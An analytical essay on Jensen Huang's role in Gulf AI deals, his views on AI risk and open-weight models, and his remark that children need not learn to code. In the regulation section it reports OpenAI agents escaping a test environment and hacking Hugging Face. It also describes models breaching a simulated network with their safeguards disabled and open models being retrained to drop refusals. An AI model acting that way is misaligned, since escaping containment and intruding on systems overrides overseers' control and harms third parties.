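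Some Gulf policy uses language like Huang's. Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025–2027, for example, aims to move all government operations to a "sovereign cloud". But sovereign clouds were an established idea before Huang took up sovereign AI, so the phrase may not have come from him.

Huang based his Dubai argument on a country's data, language and culture, but Gulf leaders mostly gave other reasons. He told Stratechery that they saw "an abundance of energy and a shortage of labor" and wanted to use the first to make up for the second. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, and the official announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus promised quick service to nearly half the world's population. Preserving a culture takes only a modest amount of compute, far less than the campus's 5 gigawatts, most of which is for American companies and their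 customers.

The evidence is strongest for Huang's part in the deals themselves. He was in the Gulf when the countries announced them in May 2025 ("they asked me to be there") and said that Nvidia had "helped launch" Humain. He also attended the US-Saudi investment forum in Washington on 19 November 2025, hours before the Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain. His presence doesn't show that he caused the approvals, since Trump was hosting the Saudi crown prince at the same event and had his own reasons to agree. But Huang clearly had access to the decision-makers and had spent months publicly arguing for the outcome they chose.

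Huang's case in Washington also conflicted with his advice in Dubai that countries should own their AI. He told Stratechery that American policy should be about "accelerating the adoption of American technology everywhere before it's too late". He explained that a platform becomes more useful as more developers use it, which attracts more buyers and then more developers. A country that adopts an American platform may own its data centre, but it also strengthens the platform it depends on.

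Other causes explain more of the Gulf's policy than sovereign AI does. Al-Eqtisadiah describes the data centres as central to the region's plans to diversify away from oil and gas, and the Gulf states had the land, energy and capital to attempt this without any theory of sovereign AI. Their energy is limited, however. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the campus's consumption at full capacity at a quarter of the UAE's current demand. Rivalry with China also mattered, because it gave Washington a reason to offer chips to governments that would otherwise buy from Chinese companies, and to attach conditions.

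The Gulf would probably have built large data centres even if Huang had never gone to Dubai. He mattered more as a supplier and lobbyist who helped make American chips available than as someone whose idea governments adopted. The outcome also fits the idea of sovereign AI poorly, because although the UAE has more compute planned on its territory than almost any other country, it has in return accepted American control over who may use the chips.

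### After Huang

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. The company said it expected to meet its commitments to customers without interruption.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the relationship with Nvidia was "pretty solid and institutional". He expects the direction to stay the same because the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. But he called Huang "the main driver" and thinks some momentum will be lost without him. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honour its contracts, but predicts fewer showy new deals and more attention to compliance, including checks on who ends up using the chips.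 He said Huang was the public face of the sovereign AI pitch and that his relationships with Gulf leaders "will be hard to replace quickly".

Nvidia's first steps fit Winter-Levy's prediction. On 17 November it responded to security concerns by announcing a board-level National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s CEO Transition Puts Gulf Deals and China Strategy in Focus* (2026). The report found no Gulf project whose schedule or commitments had changed. Irina Tsukerman, an analyst it cites, thinks the change could slow negotiations over data centres and make talks with Washington about chips harder.

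Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai developer Damac, and the Saudi investor Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed called losing Huang a mistake in The National's *Gulf business leaders rally behind Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). However, Gulf access to chips depends more on the US government than on Nvidia's chief executive. For G42, the deadline of 6 April 2027 is likely to matter more than the choice of Huang's successor.

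## Was he right about AI fears and about children learning to code?

Huang's remarks about AI fears and about children learning to code both assume that anyone can now use AI. "The technology divide has been completely closed," he told Al Olama. If anyone can use AI by talking to it, people who call it too complicated or dangerous for others seem mistaken, and children no longer need a programming language to command a computer.

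The premise is mostly true of people who are online, but the International Telecommunication Union estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. Using AI is also different from controlling it, as Anthropic's foreign customers found when they lost access to its best models in June 2026. By that month, Huang's claim was milder. Boak (2026), in *AP Exclusive*, reported him as saying only that AI had helped to close the divide in America.

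### Who gains from fear?

Huang agreed in Dubai that people must "develop the technology safely", apply it safely and help others to use it safely. He then said there were "some interests to scare people about this new technology", who wanted others to do nothing and "rely on them to do it". BusinessLIVE's word "overblown" fairly describes his tone, but he never said how large any danger was. When Al Olama asked where AI could really do harm, Huang talked mainly about who profits from fear.

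Huang named nobody. Altman was an obvious candidate because he had been calling for an international regulator, as he did again at the summit the next day. But Newsday (2024), which carried the Associated Press report, quotes him as "not that interested in the killer robots". He worried more about "very subtle societal misalignments", where widely used AI systems cause serious harm that nobody intended. Altman wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and said that AI companies should not be in charge of writing the rules. He did not tell other countries in these remarks to leave AI to OpenAI. Still, inspections tend to favour companies that can afford to comply, so the proposal could have served OpenAI's interests whatever Altman's reasons were.

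Better evidence for Huang came in July 2026, when *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) cited a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls amid a dispute over whether to share advanced AI widely. Both companies make most of their money from models whose weights they keep private. But commercial interest can't explain all of the alarm. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 and has no model to sell. He puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%, according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

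A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a danger is real. A company that sells smoke alarms has a reason to talk about fires, but fires are still a real danger. Nvidia had a motive too, since rules that slow AI development would probably reduce its chip sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that open models are cheaper, which could leave customers with more to spend on hardware.

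### Are product rules enough?

Huang wanted to extend the existing rules for cars, aircraft and medicine because he expected AI to arrive "through products and services". This is sensible for many uses, since a medical regulator understands the harm a wrong diagnosis can do much better than a new AI agency would. Huang gave a good example in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, when he said that a self-driving car should have to pass a test and get a licence, as a teenager does.

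Al Olama supported the same approach by comparing AI to electricity. Governments regulate power stations and grids as well as the uses of electricity, so the comparison also supports some rules for general AI models. Thousands of products can use one model, and the model may have a dangerous ability before anyone builds the first product.

Rules for cars or medicine would not have required anyone to check whether a general-purpose AI model can hack into computer networks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two general-purpose OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The result shows that the models themselves have this ability, but not that they could have broken into a well-defended company. The testers had switched off the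 models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

Development can also cause harm directly. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang's preferred rule, that companies release only products they have tested, doesn't prevent accidents during testing.

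The European Union regulates models as well as products. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The threshold is crude, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do, and better training methods will let developers build dangerous models with less of it. Still, the EU's approach covers the hacking case, unlike Huang's. Even the United States has moved in this direction. Boak reports that President Trump signed an order under which the government screens new models before release, but only if their developers volunteer.

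### Do open-weight models make AI safer?

Huang credited open models with making possible "innovations on safety, alignment, guard railing". He was right about safety research. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They reproduced the effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters. Other researchers can therefore repeat the work with little computing power and examine what changes inside the model, which a company's chat service doesn't let them do.

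Publishing a model's weights is risky because the developer can't recall them, and anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found a partial defence. They removed text about biological threats before training, and their models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

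Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested what an attacker could do by retraining them. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a model OpenAI already sold without publishing its weights. That was reassuring only as long as open models trailed the best closed ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, which, according to The Straits Times, rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK institute had to switch off safeguards for its test, but any criminal could do the same with an open-weight model of similar ability.

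Huang's answer to this, which he gave the Milken audience, was that the best defence against a powerful hacking model is "an abundance of cheap force", meaning large numbers of open models that watch for intruders. Defenders outnumber attackers, so they would have more AI in total. An open-weight model also lets a hospital or bank check its own code without sending it to an outside company. But attackers can run the same models, and they need only one organisation that has not repaired a flaw. Nvidia and dozens of other companies made the defensive case in a public letter that July, but Huang gave no measurement of which side gains more, and the passage The Straits Times quotes from the letter doesn't include one.

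His argument is therefore stronger for Llama 2, the example in 2024, than for a model near the frontier. Publishing Llama 2 helped researchers a lot without helping attackers much.

### His later views on AI risk

In June 2026 Huang told the Associated Press that "we need to create new social norms", and advised everybody to use AI. He compared AI to cars, which people once portrayed as killers of children. He said society adapted by building pavements and crossings, and by keeping children from playing in the street. But the danger to children was real, and governments also responded with driving licences, speed limits and safety standards. Huang accepted in the same interview that AI needs some regulation and safety standards.

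He was less consistent in September. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reported his view that market forces could manage the risks. A day later, at a meeting held by King Charles in Scotland, he said that "whenever new laws are needed", governments should add them to the existing ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the people predicting it must have "ulterior reasons". But he also called concern about safety legitimate (Hong, 2026, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*).

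Huang gave his fullest statement in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*. He objected that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". As Scribner points out, Hinton had himself called such figures a "wild guess". Huang and Hinton therefore disagree less about the evidence than about what to say when there is little of it. A lack of data is a reason to distrust a precise 10%, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

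Klein also raised a letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI labs, who said that competition kept each company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejected this but supported the letter's call for outside safety auditors. He also said that if labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". That goes well beyond what he said in Dubai, because it would restrict developers before there is any product.

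### What he said about programming

Huang's other contested answer came when Al Olama asked what people should teach their children. He recalled that for ten or fifteen years almost every speaker on such a stage had said it was "vital that your children learn computer science". He said the truth was "almost exactly the opposite", because the industry's job was to build computers "such that nobody has to program". He denied that children need to learn programming but didn't tell them to avoid it.

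"Almost exactly the opposite" was easy to misunderstand, however. Slashdot ran the story under a stronger headline, theodp's *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*. According to TechSpot (2024), when reporters asked Huang about it at Nvidia's conference in March 2024, he kept to the narrower claim that people would be able to succeed without knowing how to program. He compared programming to juggling, playing the piano and calculus, and encouraged anyone who wanted to learn it, "because we're hiring programmers".

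John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, partly agreed with Huang. He wrote in February 2024 that coding "was never the source of value" and that the core skill was solving problems. He expected the discipline and precision of programming to remain useful but no longer be a barrier to entry.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course company Coursera, was much more critical. In March 2025 he wrote in *Learn the Language of Software*, without naming Huang, that discouraging people from programming because AI will automate it would be seen as "some of the worst career advice ever given". Ng argued that programming had become easier many times before, such as when keyboards replaced punch cards, and that each time it became more worthwhile to learn. He also thought that knowing a field helps people instruct AI. A collaborator who had studied art history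 got better pictures from an image generator than Ng did, because he knew the names of styles and techniques. Ng sells programming courses, so he too had a financial interest in the answer.

Ng and Huang were partly talking about different things. Huang's remark could mean that people can use computers without programming, that the world will need fewer programmers, or that children gain little from learning to program.

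### Can people do without programming?

Huang's prediction about using computers has largely come true, and sooner than most people expected. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing that October. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. People with no training can now describe a website or a small program in ordinary language and get a working version.

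People who can't code may not be able to tell whether software that AI writes for them is safe. Semafor reported in May 2025 that 170 of 1,645 applications made with Lovable, a service that builds software from users' descriptions, let outsiders see users' personal data. Better models should make such mistakes rarer, but someone still has to know what to check.

Studies of professionals also suggest that writing code was only part of the job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in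 September 2026. People still have to decide what to build, check it and find users, though not all of these tasks require someone who can write code by hand.

### Will there be fewer programmers?

Huang told the Milken audience that "the number of software engineering jobs is rising, not declining", but gave no figures. He said a software engineer's purpose was to solve problems and that coding was only a task. Companies that can build more software for the same money may well want more of it.

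The evidence is less encouraging for beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*) found in American payroll records that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers. AI is a plausible cause, since it does best at the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give to new staff. But overhiring during the pandemic and higher interest rates may also have contributed, and the decline began before AI could write much useful code. The data end before the arrival of the far more capable coding agents of 2026.

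In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of the responding university departments reported a fall in undergraduate computing enrolment. The decline may reflect the job market more than anything Huang said, and it could lead to a shortage of graduates if demand recovers.

Huang has himself warned about this kind of mistake. He often cites Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists because computers were learning to read scans. Computers did learn to read them, but Huang says hospitals wanted more radiologists, and the world would have run short if everyone had followed the advice. His own remark in Dubai was milder than Hinton's, but a parent who acted on it would be taking a similar risk. His choice in Dubai had been human biology, but in April 2026 he spoke well of engineering as a career for the AI era, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says this career path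 will thrive* (Fore, 2026).

### What do children gain from learning it?

Few children who learn programming at school become programmers, so the case for teaching it depends mostly on what else they learn. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies. On average, learning to program improved other skills, such as mathematics and reasoning, by about 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The effect on literacy was weaker. The studies mostly compared programming with ordinary lessons, so they don't show that it works better than an equally well-designed course in something else.

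Letting AI write the code may remove some of the benefit of learning to code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. The half who had an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just had it do the work. The experiment was small, and it tested adults shortly after a single session. But if professionals learn less this way, children who have never programmed probably would too.

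Huang's argument about children learning to code is the weakest part of his case. Calculators made long division unnecessary for most jobs, but schools still teach arithmetic because pupils need it to judge whether an answer is plausible. Programming might have a similar place in the curriculum, as a skill that is useful to most children even if few of them need it. That view is closer to his March 2024 comparison with calculus than to his "almost exactly the opposite" remark in Dubai.

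The UAE has promoted both coding and AI skills. Dubai launched One Million Arab Coders in 2017, and in 2024, the year of Huang's visit, it announced One Million Prompters, to train people to give AI good instructions. From the 2025–26 school year, the country made AI a subject in all government schools, from kindergarten to grade 12. Young children compare machines with people, and older ones study data, algorithms and bias before practising prompts in the upper grades. Schools teach AI within their existing computing and design lessons, as an addition to the older computing curriculum rather than a replacement.
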